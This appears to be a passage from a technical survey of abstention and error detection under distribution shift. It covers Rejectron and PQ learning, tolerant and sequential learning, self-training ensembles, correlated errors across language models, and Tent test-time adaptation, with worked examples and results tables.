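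If the cells miss part of the shift, the guarantee can fail without warning. Liu and colleagues simulated this by moving target inputs within each cell towards the kinds that the model more often gets wrong, while keeping the number in each cell the same. Covariate shift still held, and no density ratio exceeded the limit of 10. Because the cell counts had not changed, the procedure kept certifying the same threshold in every run. The true error at that threshold rose from 18.4% to 20.8%, above the 20% target, so every certificate was wrong. With the strongest version of this shift, the procedure exceeded the error target in no runs at the smaller sample sizes and in every run at the larger ones, because more data led it to certify a more permissive threshold. It never exceeded the target when the density ratios were known.

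On the NewsQA data with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Liu and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 cells and several limits on the density ratio. All 11 variants refused, so the refusal did not depend on these choices, but this does not show that any of the cells were suitable. Using bands of the confidence score as cells would bring back the confidence-band method's assumption, which did not hold for BERT.

The covariate shift assumption would also fail if the two datasets' annotators disagreed about what counts as a correct answer to the same question. Accepting partial matches reduces this risk. Some kinds of news question may also never occur in SQuAD, but the limit on the density ratio rules this out by assumption.

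Liu and colleagues calculate how many such unfamiliar inputs would make certification impossible. In the NewsQA test, the system must answer at least 60% of inputs, and at most 10% of its answers may be wrong. At 60% coverage, that allows wrong answers on 6% of all inputs. Because the source labels contain no information about unfamiliar inputs, the model could be wrong on all of them. At least 54% of all inputs must therefore be familiar ones that the system answers. If more than 46% are unfamiliar, no procedure can guarantee both targets, however many source labels it has. In general, the limit is 1 − (1 − α)β, where α is the maximum error and β is the minimum coverage. An engineer may not notice that the limit has been exceeded, because the estimated ratios can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs that fall into the same cells as familiar ones.

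## Rejectron: guarantees under arbitrary covariate shift

Weighting source labels gives no information about target inputs that never occur in the source domain. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any number of such inputs. Its algorithm, Rejectron, uses unlabeled target inputs to find regions where the source labels do not determine the correct label, and abstains there. It assumes that a single function from a known class, such as the linear classifiers, correctly labels every input in both domains, but it does not require a limit on the density ratio.

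### The PQ learning setting

The setting is called PQ learning, after the source distribution P and the target distribution Q. The learner receives *n* labeled inputs from P and *n* unlabeled inputs from Q, and there are two possible labels. It returns a classifier *h* and a set of inputs that *h* may answer. With high probability, two shares must both be small:

- **Target errors:** the share of all target inputs that the system answers wrongly.
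- **Source rejections:** the share of source inputs on which the system abstains.

A system that always abstains makes no errors on target inputs but rejects every source input. The definition does not limit abstention on target inputs, because all of them may be unfamiliar.

Low target errors do not ensure a low selective error, which equals target errors divided by coverage.

### The algorithm

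Rejectron has one main setting, a tolerance ε.

1. Fit a classifier *h* from the class to the labeled source examples.
2. Search the class for a challenger, a classifier that agrees with *h* on the source examples but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted target inputs as possible.
3. If the best challenger disagrees with *h* on at most a share ε of all target inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, abstain from now on wherever the challenger and *h* disagree, and return to step 2.

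Step 2 scores each challenger by the share of target inputs on which it disagrees with *h*, minus *n* + 1 times the share of source examples on which it disagrees with *h*. Disagreeing on a single source example lowers the score by (*n* + 1)/*n*, which is more than disagreeing on every target input could add. The highest-scoring challenger therefore agrees with *h* on all source examples.

Ordinary training can carry out this search. The engineer builds a dataset containing *n* + 1 copies of each source example with *h*'s label, and one copy of each accepted target input with the opposite of *h*'s label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the best challenger.

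The true labeling function is a possible challenger, since it agrees with *h* on every source example. If *h* answered more than a fraction ε of the target inputs incorrectly, the true function would disagree with *h* on all of them, and the algorithm could not stop. So when the algorithm stops, *h* answers at most a fraction ε of the target inputs in the sample incorrectly.

The algorithm rejects few source inputs because it never rejects a labeled source example. Each round removes more than a share ε of the target inputs, so the algorithm runs for fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a few classifiers define the accepted region. A region this simple that contains all *n* labeled source examples will also contain most future source inputs, if *n* is large enough.

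### Thresholds and intervals

The function class determines which inputs Rejectron rejects. Suppose inputs are single numbers and all source inputs lie between 0 and 1. The labels are "no" up to 0.48 and "yes" from 0.52 to 1, with no source examples in between. One engineer assumes that every label above some threshold is "yes", while another assumes this only for labels inside some interval. Both fit a classifier that switches to "yes" at 0.50, and the fitted interval ends at 1. The tolerance is 5%.

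| Target inputs | Share | Threshold class | Interval class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.48 | 20% | answers "no" | answers "no" |
| 0.48 to 0.50 | 8% | abstains | abstains |
| 0.50 to 0.52 | 2% | answers "yes" | answers "yes" |
| 0.52 to 1 | 10% | answers "yes" | answers "yes" |
| 1 to 2 | 60% | answers "yes" | abstains |

With threshold classifiers, a challenger can move the boundary anywhere between 0.48 and 0.52. Moving it down disputes 8% of the target inputs, so the system abstains on those. Moving it up disputes only 2%, so the algorithm stops. Every threshold that fits the source labels gives "yes" above 1, so the system answers "yes" there even though the source data has no examples in that region.

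An interval that fits the source labels can end anywhere from 1 to 2. A challenger that ends at 2 disagrees with the classifier on all the inputs above 1, so the system abstains on them. Coverage is 32%, compared with 92% for thresholds.

The higher coverage is safe only if the threshold assumption is right. If the true interval ends at 1.5 and the inputs between 1 and 2 are evenly spread, the threshold system gets half of them wrong, and its selective error is about 33%. Both classes fit the source labels perfectly, so neither the source labels nor the unlabeled target inputs can reveal the mistake.

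The target inputs matter most when every source label is "no". An interval of "yes" labels could then lie in any gap between neighboring source inputs, and abstaining in every gap would mean abstaining almost everywhere. Rejectron abstains in a gap only if more than 5% of target inputs fall into it. It abstains on a dense cluster of target inputs in one gap but answers "no" to the same number spread over many gaps, because any interval containing them all would also contain a source input labeled "no".

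### Error and rejection bounds

The guarantee depends on the complexity of the class, measured by its VC dimension *d*. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every combination of labels. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold gives "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three numbers but not the middle one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

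target errors ≤ 2ε\* and source rejections ≤ ε\*

where ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*

if the engineer sets the tolerance to ε\*. For intervals and δ = 5%, 10,000 examples of each kind limit target errors to 26% and source rejections to 13%. A million of each reduce the limits to 3.1% and 1.5%. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the limit on source rejections stays above 100% until *n* exceeds 150 million. The theorem is therefore of little direct use for large neural networks, although disagreement between networks can still help to detect errors in practice.

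Halving ε\* takes roughly four times as many examples, whereas halving the error without a shift takes roughly twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can avoid this slower rate, even with unlimited unlabeled target inputs. A higher tolerance reduces source rejections but increases target errors.

A similar guarantee holds against an adversary who knows *h* and replaces any number of test inputs. It limits both the errors on the altered test set and the abstentions on inputs the adversary did not change.

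Label noise weakens the guarantee considerably. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best function in the class has an error of up to η in each domain, no learner can always keep both target errors and source rejections below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%. A version of Rejectron with a smaller penalty for disputing source examples comes close to the best possible guarantee.

### Coverage on the target domain

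Rejectron's coverage of the target domain depends on how much the domains overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

target rejections ≤ source rejections + total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. In the easy-and-hard example, hard questions make up 20% of the source domain and 80% of the target domain, so the distance is 0.6. Under this bound, a system that abstains on 1% of source inputs could abstain on up to 61% of target inputs. The density ratio gives a tighter bound of 4%, because no question is more than four times as common in the target domain as in the source domain.

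If the domains share no inputs, a system can meet the PQ requirements by abstaining on every target input, because it makes no target errors and need not reject any source inputs. The PQ guarantee therefore does not include a minimum coverage. *Certify or Refuse* does guarantee one, but it assumes that there are no unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues point out that later work on tolerant learning and injected inputs, discussed below, does not guarantee a minimum coverage either.

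An engineer who has measured coverage can also use the bound on target errors to bound selective error. With a million examples of each kind, target errors for intervals are at most 3.1%. Selective error is then at most about 10% if the system answers 30% of target inputs, but the bound rises to 61% if it answers only 5%.

### Experiments on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified method on images of eight letters, training on 56,000 lowercase images. Each of the two target sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lowercase letters. The other half were capitals in the natural test and thousands of nearly identical copies of one misclassified image per letter in the adversarial test.

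The experiments used one round of URejectron, a variant that needs no source labels to decide where to abstain, instead of Rejectron's search for challengers. The full version of URejectron looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on source inputs but disagree on many target inputs. The simplified version in the experiments trains a classifier to tell source images from target images and abstains on the images that look most like target images.

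In both tests, a suitable threshold kept the share of source images rejected and the error among answered target images low. The results are curves over all thresholds and do not include coverage at a fixed error rate. An engineer could choose a threshold by this share of rejected source images, but would need labels to check the target error.

Handling the capitals did not require target data. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain using only source data, rejected 45.9% of the natural test set and had an error of 0.8%. It failed on the repeated mistakes, with a reported error of 76.8% after rejecting 24.0% of the images. That error cannot be for the full test set, half of which was copies, because the copies could make up at most 66% of the answered images. Still, a selector that ignores the target inputs cannot detect that the same mistake occurs thousands of times.

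### Making the search feasible

Finding the best challenger can be computationally infeasible because the artificial training set contains contradictory labels, and minimizing errors on such data is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that a reliable learner, which is a weaker tool, is enough. It finds a classifier that has almost no false positives and misses only slightly more positives than the best function in the class with no false positives.

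Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains a classifier on source data and splits the inputs by its prediction. For inputs predicted "no", it builds a dataset in which source examples keep their true labels and all target inputs are labeled "yes". A reliable learner then finds a region that contains many target inputs but almost no source examples labeled "no". The system abstains in that region, and the search repeats until the learner finds too few target inputs to reject. Inputs predicted "yes" go through the same procedure with the labels swapped. The true labeling function again guarantees progress, because it picks out the target inputs wrongly predicted "no" without including any source example labeled "no".

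The split matters because a classifier from the same class may be unable to separate source inputs from target inputs directly. Suppose the source inputs are the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the target domain adds (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the class contains all classifiers whose boundary is a line through the origin. Such a line puts opposite points on opposite sides, so it cannot separate the two source points from the two added points. After the split, each part contains one source point and one added point, which a line through the origin can separate.

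Kalai and Kanade proved that a class is efficiently PQ learnable exactly when it is efficiently reliably learnable. As a result, some classes that are easy to learn without covariate shift are hard to PQ learn. For example, an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions (rules that require several conditions at once) would also solve the long-open problem of learning DNF formulas, which are lists of alternative conjunctions.

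Another way around the difficulty is to assume that source inputs have a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. The algorithm in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) searches for a polynomial in the features whose average square is much larger on target inputs than on source inputs. It abstains where this polynomial is very large, because nearly all inputs there come from the target domain. It repeats both steps until no such polynomial remains.

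For linear boundaries with *p* features and noise-free labels, the running time grows as *p* to a power proportional to log(1/ε). No earlier PQ method for such boundaries had a running time polynomial in *p* at a fixed error level. With noisy labels, the exponent grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a noisy-label bound that separates the best function's source error from its target error and multiplies only the source error by an adjustable factor.

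### Accepting or rejecting a whole domain

Some applications only require deciding whether a model can be used in a new domain at all. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a learner that either rejects the entire target domain or accepts it and answers every input. With high probability, its error must be at most ε if it accepts, and it must accept if the source and target inputs have the same distribution.

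One of their methods compares the two domains' moments, which are the averages of products of up to *k* features. If any moment differs too much, the method rejects the target domain. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree *k* to the source labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. When the moments match, the squared difference between two such polynomials has nearly the same average in both domains, so a good fit carries over from source to target. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to regression.

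The moment test can reject a domain after a tiny, harmless shift. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan therefore require a tolerant learner to accept whenever the total variation distance between source and target is at most θ, and they show how to build one from a PQ learner. Suppose the PQ learner errs on 1% of target inputs and rejects 1% of source inputs, and θ is 5%. It should then abstain on at most 1% + 5% = 6% of target inputs. The tolerant learner accepts the domain if the observed abstention rate is at most 6% plus a margin for sampling error, and then answers every input. Even if it is wrong on every input that the PQ learner would have rejected, its error is at most 1% + 6% = 7%, plus the margin.

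Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting whole domains is no easier than choosing which individual inputs to reject, if the source distribution can be anything. A learner that rejects a domain has detected a difference between source and target inputs. Their procedure uses such differences to divide the input space and runs the learner again on each part. At the end, the learner accepts some parts, the system abstains on parts that contain almost only target inputs, and target inputs rarely fall in the remaining parts.

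The hardness results for PQ learning therefore also apply to accepting or rejecting whole domains, even for linear boundaries. But if the learner can also request labels for source-domain inputs of its choice before it sees the target inputs, an efficient PQ method exists for linear boundaries, with no assumptions about either distribution.

### Streams of inputs and sequences of actions

Rejectron needs a batch of target inputs before it decides where to abstain. In a sequential version of the problem, inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may insert any number of its own into a stream of clean inputs. All labels remain correct, and the learner sees each label after answering or abstaining. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

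*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for a learner that knows the distribution of clean inputs. When learning intervals from a stream of 10,000 inputs, the method makes at most 64 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two clean inputs.

The guarantees are weaker if the clean distribution is unknown. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Over *T* inputs, abstentions on clean inputs and mistakes each grow roughly as *T* to the power 3/4. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(*dT*). *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) had already shown that growth of at least √*T* is unavoidable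 for some classes, even with a VC dimension of 1.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. The learner sees the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the states in a new one. For example, dashcam videos from another city show where cars went but not how their drivers steered. The method, SeqRejectron, follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit them would act differently.

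If Rejectron were applied separately at each of *H* steps, the number of demonstrations needed would grow as *H*². SeqRejectron checks whole sequences instead. For deterministic policies, the number of demonstrations it needs does not grow with *H* as long as the total loss over a sequence stays bounded. As in PQ learning, the guarantee limits how often the system stops in the training environment, but not in the new one.

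## Self-training ensembles: detecting errors on unlabeled target inputs

Rejectron's search for classifiers that disagree with the model has a practical counterpart for neural networks in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). To detect a deployed model's errors in the target domain, the method leaves that model unchanged and trains a separate ensemble of check models, which should disagree with it where it is wrong and agree where it is right.

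### The training loop

The method needs the labeled source examples and a batch of unlabeled target inputs.

1. Train several check models on the source examples.
2. Run the check models on the target inputs and take a majority vote on each. Mark every input where the vote differs from the deployed model's answer.
3. Use the vote on each marked input as a pseudo-label, which is a model's prediction that then serves as a training label.
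4. Retrain the check models on the source examples and the marked inputs, giving the marked inputs a small weight, and return to step 2.

After a few rounds, the marked inputs are the predicted errors, and the share of unmarked inputs is the estimated accuracy. The pseudo-labels can be wrong, but they have to differ from the deployed model's answers so that the check models keep disagreeing with it on the marked inputs and learn to disagree on similar ones.

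Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of ensemble. In the first, each check model starts from different random weights. In the second, the check models are copies of a single network, saved after each pass through the data. That network is trained to produce similar internal representations for source and target inputs, which can make the check models more accurate in the target domain.

### When disagreement reveals an error

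The theory requires three things of the check models:

- They are rarely wrong where the deployed model is right.
- They rarely agree with the deployed model on inputs that are already marked.
- On the deployed model's other errors, they are either almost always right or diverse, meaning that they often disagree with each other.

Diversity helps because it limits how many check models can share the deployed model's wrong answer. If a fraction *a* of them give that answer, two check models drawn at random agree with probability at least *a*². So if two such models disagree 36% of the time, *a* is at most √0.64, or 80%.

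An error stays hidden when the check models make the same mistake. Suppose the source photos show wolves only in snow and dogs only on grass, so every network trained on them learns to treat snow as a sign of a wolf. The table shows 100 target photos and the votes of five check models.

| Target photos | Number | Deployed model | Check models | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 70 | cat | 5 cat | no |
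| Foxes at night | 10 | dog | 4 fox, 1 dog | yes |
| Tapirs, absent from the source data | 10 | pig | 2 bear, 1 pig, 1 cow, 1 horse | yes |
| Huskies in snow | 10 | wolf | 5 wolf | no |

The vote labels the foxes correctly and the tapirs incorrectly, but it exposes the error in both cases. The estimated accuracy is 80%, while the true accuracy is 70%. If the system answers only the unmarked photos, its selective error is 12.5%, all from the huskies. Retraining adds photos labeled "fox" and "bear", which don't train the check models to stop labeling huskies as wolves.

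Chen and colleagues measured these properties on six pairs of source and target datasets. The check models were wrong on 2% to 11% of the inputs that the deployed model got right, and agreed with it on at most 4% of the marked inputs. Diversity on the remaining errors was lower, between 9% and 27%. The theorem explains why the method can work, but at these values its guarantees are too weak to show how well it works in practice. For one pair, with DSLR photos as the source and webcam photos as the target, its bound on the error of the accuracy estimate is no tighter than 62 percentage points, although the actual error was 0.9 points.

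### Results on 59 dataset pairs

The experiments covered five groups of shifts:

- **Digits:** 12 pairs drawn from four collections of digit images.
- **Office-31:** 6 pairs of photo collections showing 31 kinds of object.
- **CIFAR-10-C:** 19 kinds of image damage at the highest severity.
- **iWildCam:** 10 sets of wildlife photos from cameras in new places.
- **Amazon reviews:** 12 pairs of product types, with reviews to classify as positive or negative.

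The next table gives the average error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points. Proxy Risk is an earlier method that trains a single check model to disagree with the deployed model as much as possible over all target inputs.

| Shift | Average confidence | Proxy Risk | Random starts | Matched representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office-31 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
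| CIFAR-10-C | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| iWildCam | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Matching representations across domains worked best except on iWildCam, where the domains have different mixes of species and matching can align images of different species. The later paper *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* trains a critic to disagree with the classifier, as Proxy Risk does, but uses the critic to bound overall error.

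The F1 score measures how well the method detects individual errors. It combines precision, the share of marked inputs that are errors, with recall, the share of errors that the method marks. It is 1 if both are perfect.

| Shift | Top probability | Proxy Risk | Random starts | Matched representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Office-31 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
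| CIFAR-10-C | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| iWildCam | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The ensembles' advantage over top probability may come partly from the threshold used for top probability. Chen and colleagues set it to *t*, the cut-off from Average Thresholded Confidence. If a digit classifier is wrong on 1% of source images, this threshold marks only the least confident 1% of source images as errors, and it is likely to be far too lenient after a large shift. The ensemble can mark more inputs when the target domain is harder. A comparison in which both methods marked the same number of inputs would show whether disagreement also ranks errors better than confidence does.

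The results on the reviews show that an accuracy estimate can be good even when error detection is poor. The estimate was off by only 1.8 points, but an F1 score of 0.43 means that the method missed many errors or flagged many correct answers. These two kinds of mistake offset each other when the errors are counted. Diversity is also less useful with two classes, because a check model that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right.

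Retraining helped most when the first ensemble shared many of the deployed model's errors. For a model trained on MNIST digits and tested on MNIST-M, which adds colored backgrounds, retraining lowered the estimated accuracy from 33.1% to 27.5%, close to the true 27.2%. For a model trained on Amazon product photos and tested on webcam photos, retraining lowered the estimate too much, from 74.3% to 70.6%, when the true accuracy was 73.0%.

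### From marked inputs to abstention

The simplest abstention rule is to answer the unmarked inputs. It needs no target labels, so the rule is fixed in advance, and its coverage equals the estimated accuracy. Chen and colleagues do not report selective error or coverage at a fixed error rate, but their figures allow an estimate. If the deployed model's error rate is *e* and the method marks as many inputs as there are errors, then

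selective error = (1 − F1) · *e* / (1 − *e*)

The last column of this table shows the formula's results on six target datasets, using the ensemble with matched representations. The method marked nearly the right number of inputs on each dataset, so coverage is within 4 points of the deployed model's accuracy.

| Source and target | Deployed model's accuracy | Ensemble's accuracy | F1 | Selective error |
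|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 27.2% | 94.0% | 0.99 | about 3% |
| MNIST to USPS digits | 67.6% | 92.5% | 0.94 | about 3% |
| SVHN to USPS digits | 54.5% | 67.5% | 0.79 | about 17% |
| iWildCam, target set 1 | 46.4% | 39.7% | 0.79 | about 25% |
| iWildCam, target set 2 | 46.9% | 42.7% | 0.80 | about 23% |
| iWildCam, target set 9 | 34.0% | 24.5% | 0.79 | about 41% |

The rule would meet a 20% error target on all three digit datasets but on none of the wildlife sets. An F1 score of 0.79 corresponds to a selective error of 17% in one case and 41% in another, because F1 is easier to raise when most answers are wrong. On wildlife set 9, marking every photo as an error would give an F1 score of 0.80, slightly higher than the method's.

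On MNIST-M, the ensemble would be more useful as a replacement for the deployed model than for finding its errors. The ensemble answers every image and has an error rate of 6%, whereas the abstention rule reaches 3% but leaves 73% of the images unanswered. On the wildlife photos, the ensemble is less accurate than the deployed model, so it is useful only for finding errors.

An engineer could aim for a particular error rate by using the share of check models that agree with the deployed model as a confidence score. With five check models, the score has six possible values, so the engineer can choose among at most six levels of coverage. The strictest rule answers only when all five agree with the deployed model, and in the photo example it would still answer on the huskies. As with other scores, picking the right level requires target labels or an assumption about the shift.

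Chen and colleagues tested the method on the same target inputs they had used for retraining, so an engineer would have to repeat the training for each new batch or assume that the finished ensemble also works on later inputs.

### Later tests under domain shift

After a strong shift, confidence alone can become useless for deciding when to abstain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models on increasingly damaged images. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of inputs raised accuracy at first, but the gain fell to zero as the damage increased, and abstaining lowered accuracy for the most overconfident models.

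Ordinary ensembles, which are not retrained on target inputs, have not proved a reliable way to detect errors. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) compared disagreement among three models with other confidence scores on a shifted set of machine recordings. The ensemble did not clearly beat the confidence of its best member, a logistic regression. However, without target labels, an engineer may not know which member will be best.

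In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, disagreement among five networks ranked errors worse than the ensemble's top probability did, even without a domain shift (AURC of 0.045 compared with 0.031). The researchers then applied a policy fixed on the original data to images from another dataset, and it sent 83.7% of them to a radiologist, leaving few to be classified automatically.

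Disagreement did better than confidence in a test with noisy labels instead of a new domain. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025), models predicted which laboratory experiments would succeed, and the researchers skipped the 20% with the least certain predictions. Choosing these by disagreement instead of confidence raised the success rate by 10.7%.

Self-training can also update the deployed model, but the model's mistakes then become training labels. *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* (Joo and Klabjan, 2024) attributes self-training's poor results under shift to the growing gap between confidence and accuracy. Joo and Klabjan smooth the pseudo-labels with the model's earlier predictions, which improved self-training's performance by 8% to 16%, but they did not test abstention. ASPEST, another method by Jiefeng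 Chen and colleagues, combines ensembles and self-training with a small number of target labels.

### Shared mistakes in language models

Existing language models from different developers can serve as check models without training. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their score measures how much one model's answers differ in meaning from those of the whole group. Using the same total number of samples, they compared it with self-consistency, which measures how much a model's own repeated answers differ.

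The group score gave a lower AURC on all ten tasks. When the models answered 80% of the questions, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA. Disagreement between models was most informative when a question had a single right answer. It is a weaker sign of error in summarization, because two good summaries can differ a great deal. These tests did not include a domain shift.

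Repeated samples from one model often fail the diversity condition. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether agreement among ten samples could separate a model's confident errors from its confident correct answers. The AUROC was 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another, barely better than chance, because the models repeated the same invented answers.

A second model fails in the same way if it has the same knowledge gaps. Gorbett and Jana used Qwen2.5-7B to check Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions with passages, and the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Mistral's own uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.85.

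Such overlaps are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce the same answer a third of the time, but two related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so choosing more accurate check models does not necessarily make the ensemble more diverse.

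Requiring unanimity can still catch errors that a majority vote misses. On a legal exam in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so a system that answered only when all 15 agreed would answer at most 1.6% of all questions wrongly. Its selective error would depend on how often all 15 agree.

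The choice of check model matters because some pairs of models share far more mistakes than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on graduate-level science questions. Among cases where at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47% across pairs. Measuring this share directly requires labels, and a pair with few shared mistakes in the source domain may have more in the target domain.

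## Tent and its successors: updating an image classifier on test inputs

Unlike the ensembles of Chen and colleagues, which leave the deployed model unchanged, test-time adaptation updates the model while it is in use. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts an image classifier using only the trained model and unlabeled target inputs, without the source data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes such methods as test-time learning, which changes the model, as opposed to test-time scaling, which uses more computation on each input.

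### One step of Tent

Most image classifiers contain normalization layers. Such a layer takes each channel, one of the many features that the network computes from an image, and standardizes it with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

output = γ · (input − μ) / σ + β

Tent processes each batch of target inputs in three steps:

1. Replace the means and standard deviations from the source data with those of the current batch.
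2. Predict a class for every input in the batch.
3. Change every γ and β by a small gradient step that lowers the average entropy of these predictions. The new values take effect with the next batch.

The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities *p*<sub>c</sub> is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> ln *p*<sub>c</sub>

Tent updates the scales and shifts in a classifier's normalization layers to reduce the entropy of its predictions on test inputs. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues leave the rest fixed because updating all parameters never improved on the unadapted model.

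In a simple example, a classifier with two classes and a single channel outputs the gap *d* between the two logits. With γ = 1 and β = 0, an input with a standardized value of 1 has a gap of 1. The top probability *p* is 73.1% and the entropy is 0.582. The derivative of the entropy with respect to *d* is −*d* · *p*(1 − *p*), or −0.197 here, and the derivatives with respect to γ and β have the same value. A step size of 0.5, far larger than in real use, raises both parameters by 0.098. The gap grows to 1.197, the top probability rises to 76.8% and the entropy falls to 0.542.

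The step also affects other inputs. For an input with a standardized value of −0.05, the second class had a probability of 51.2% before the step. The input's new gap is 1.098 × (−0.05) + 0.098 = 0.043, which gives the first class a probability of 51.1%. Inputs with fairly confident predictions have the most influence on how doubtful ones are classified, because the derivative is zero at a probability of 50% and largest at about 82%. If most of the fairly confident predictions are right, accuracy tends to rise.

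The table gives error rates from Wang and colleagues. The corrupted images have the highest severity.

| Shift | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| House numbers to MNIST digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

On the corrupted images, most of the gain came from the new means and standard deviations. When a model trained on MNIST digits was adapted to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. It also did not help on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photos.

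### Confidence in wrong answers

Because the entropy does not depend on the label, the prediction's probability in the example rises from 73.1% to 76.8% even if the prediction is wrong. A system with a threshold of 0.75 would abstain on this input before the step and answer it afterwards, without any new evidence that the answer is right. A threshold chosen for the original model can therefore become too lenient as adaptation continues. A certificate for that threshold does not cover the adapted model, because it applies to a fixed model.

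*Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (Zhou and Levine, 2021) compared one pass of Tent over severely corrupted images with five. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose from 62.5% after one pass to 63.5% after five, but the average difference between confidence and accuracy within confidence bands grew from 22.8 to 25.9 points. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose by 0.9 points and the difference by 0.7.

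This harms the threshold, but not necessarily the ranking. A step that only multiplied every gap by the same factor would act like a temperature below 1, and a two-class model would still rank the inputs in the same order. Changes to the shifts and to deeper layers can reorder the inputs.

### The change in confidence after long adaptation

Long adaptation can destroy most of the ranking. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 50 rounds without resetting the model. Each round went through all 15 kinds of corruption in turn. At the end, the adapted model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.583. A score that also uses the original model reached 0.894:

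confidence change = *p*<sub>adapted</sub>(*c*) − *p*<sub>original</sub>(*c*)

Here *c* is the class the original model predicts. If the original model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and the adapted model gives it 45%, the change is −15 points, which suggests that "cat" is wrong.

Confidence can fall in this way because each step follows the average gradient of a batch. An input's own gradient always raises the probability of its predicted class, but the gradients of other inputs can outweigh it. Lee and colleagues found that, among inputs with the same predicted class, the gradients of correct predictions were more aligned with one another than with those of wrong predictions. Correct predictions therefore reinforce one another, and the shared update often lowers confidence in wrong ones.

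The method updates the model only on inputs whose confidence change is zero or positive. Its loss also favors a mix of predicted classes across the batch. Every input needs a second pass through the original model. The table shows error rates.

| Dataset | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent, 1 round | Tent, 50 rounds | Tent with filter, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 18.3% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 45.8% | 14.1% |
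| CIFAR-100-C | 46.8% | 39.3% | 36.0% | 42.3% | 38.6% |
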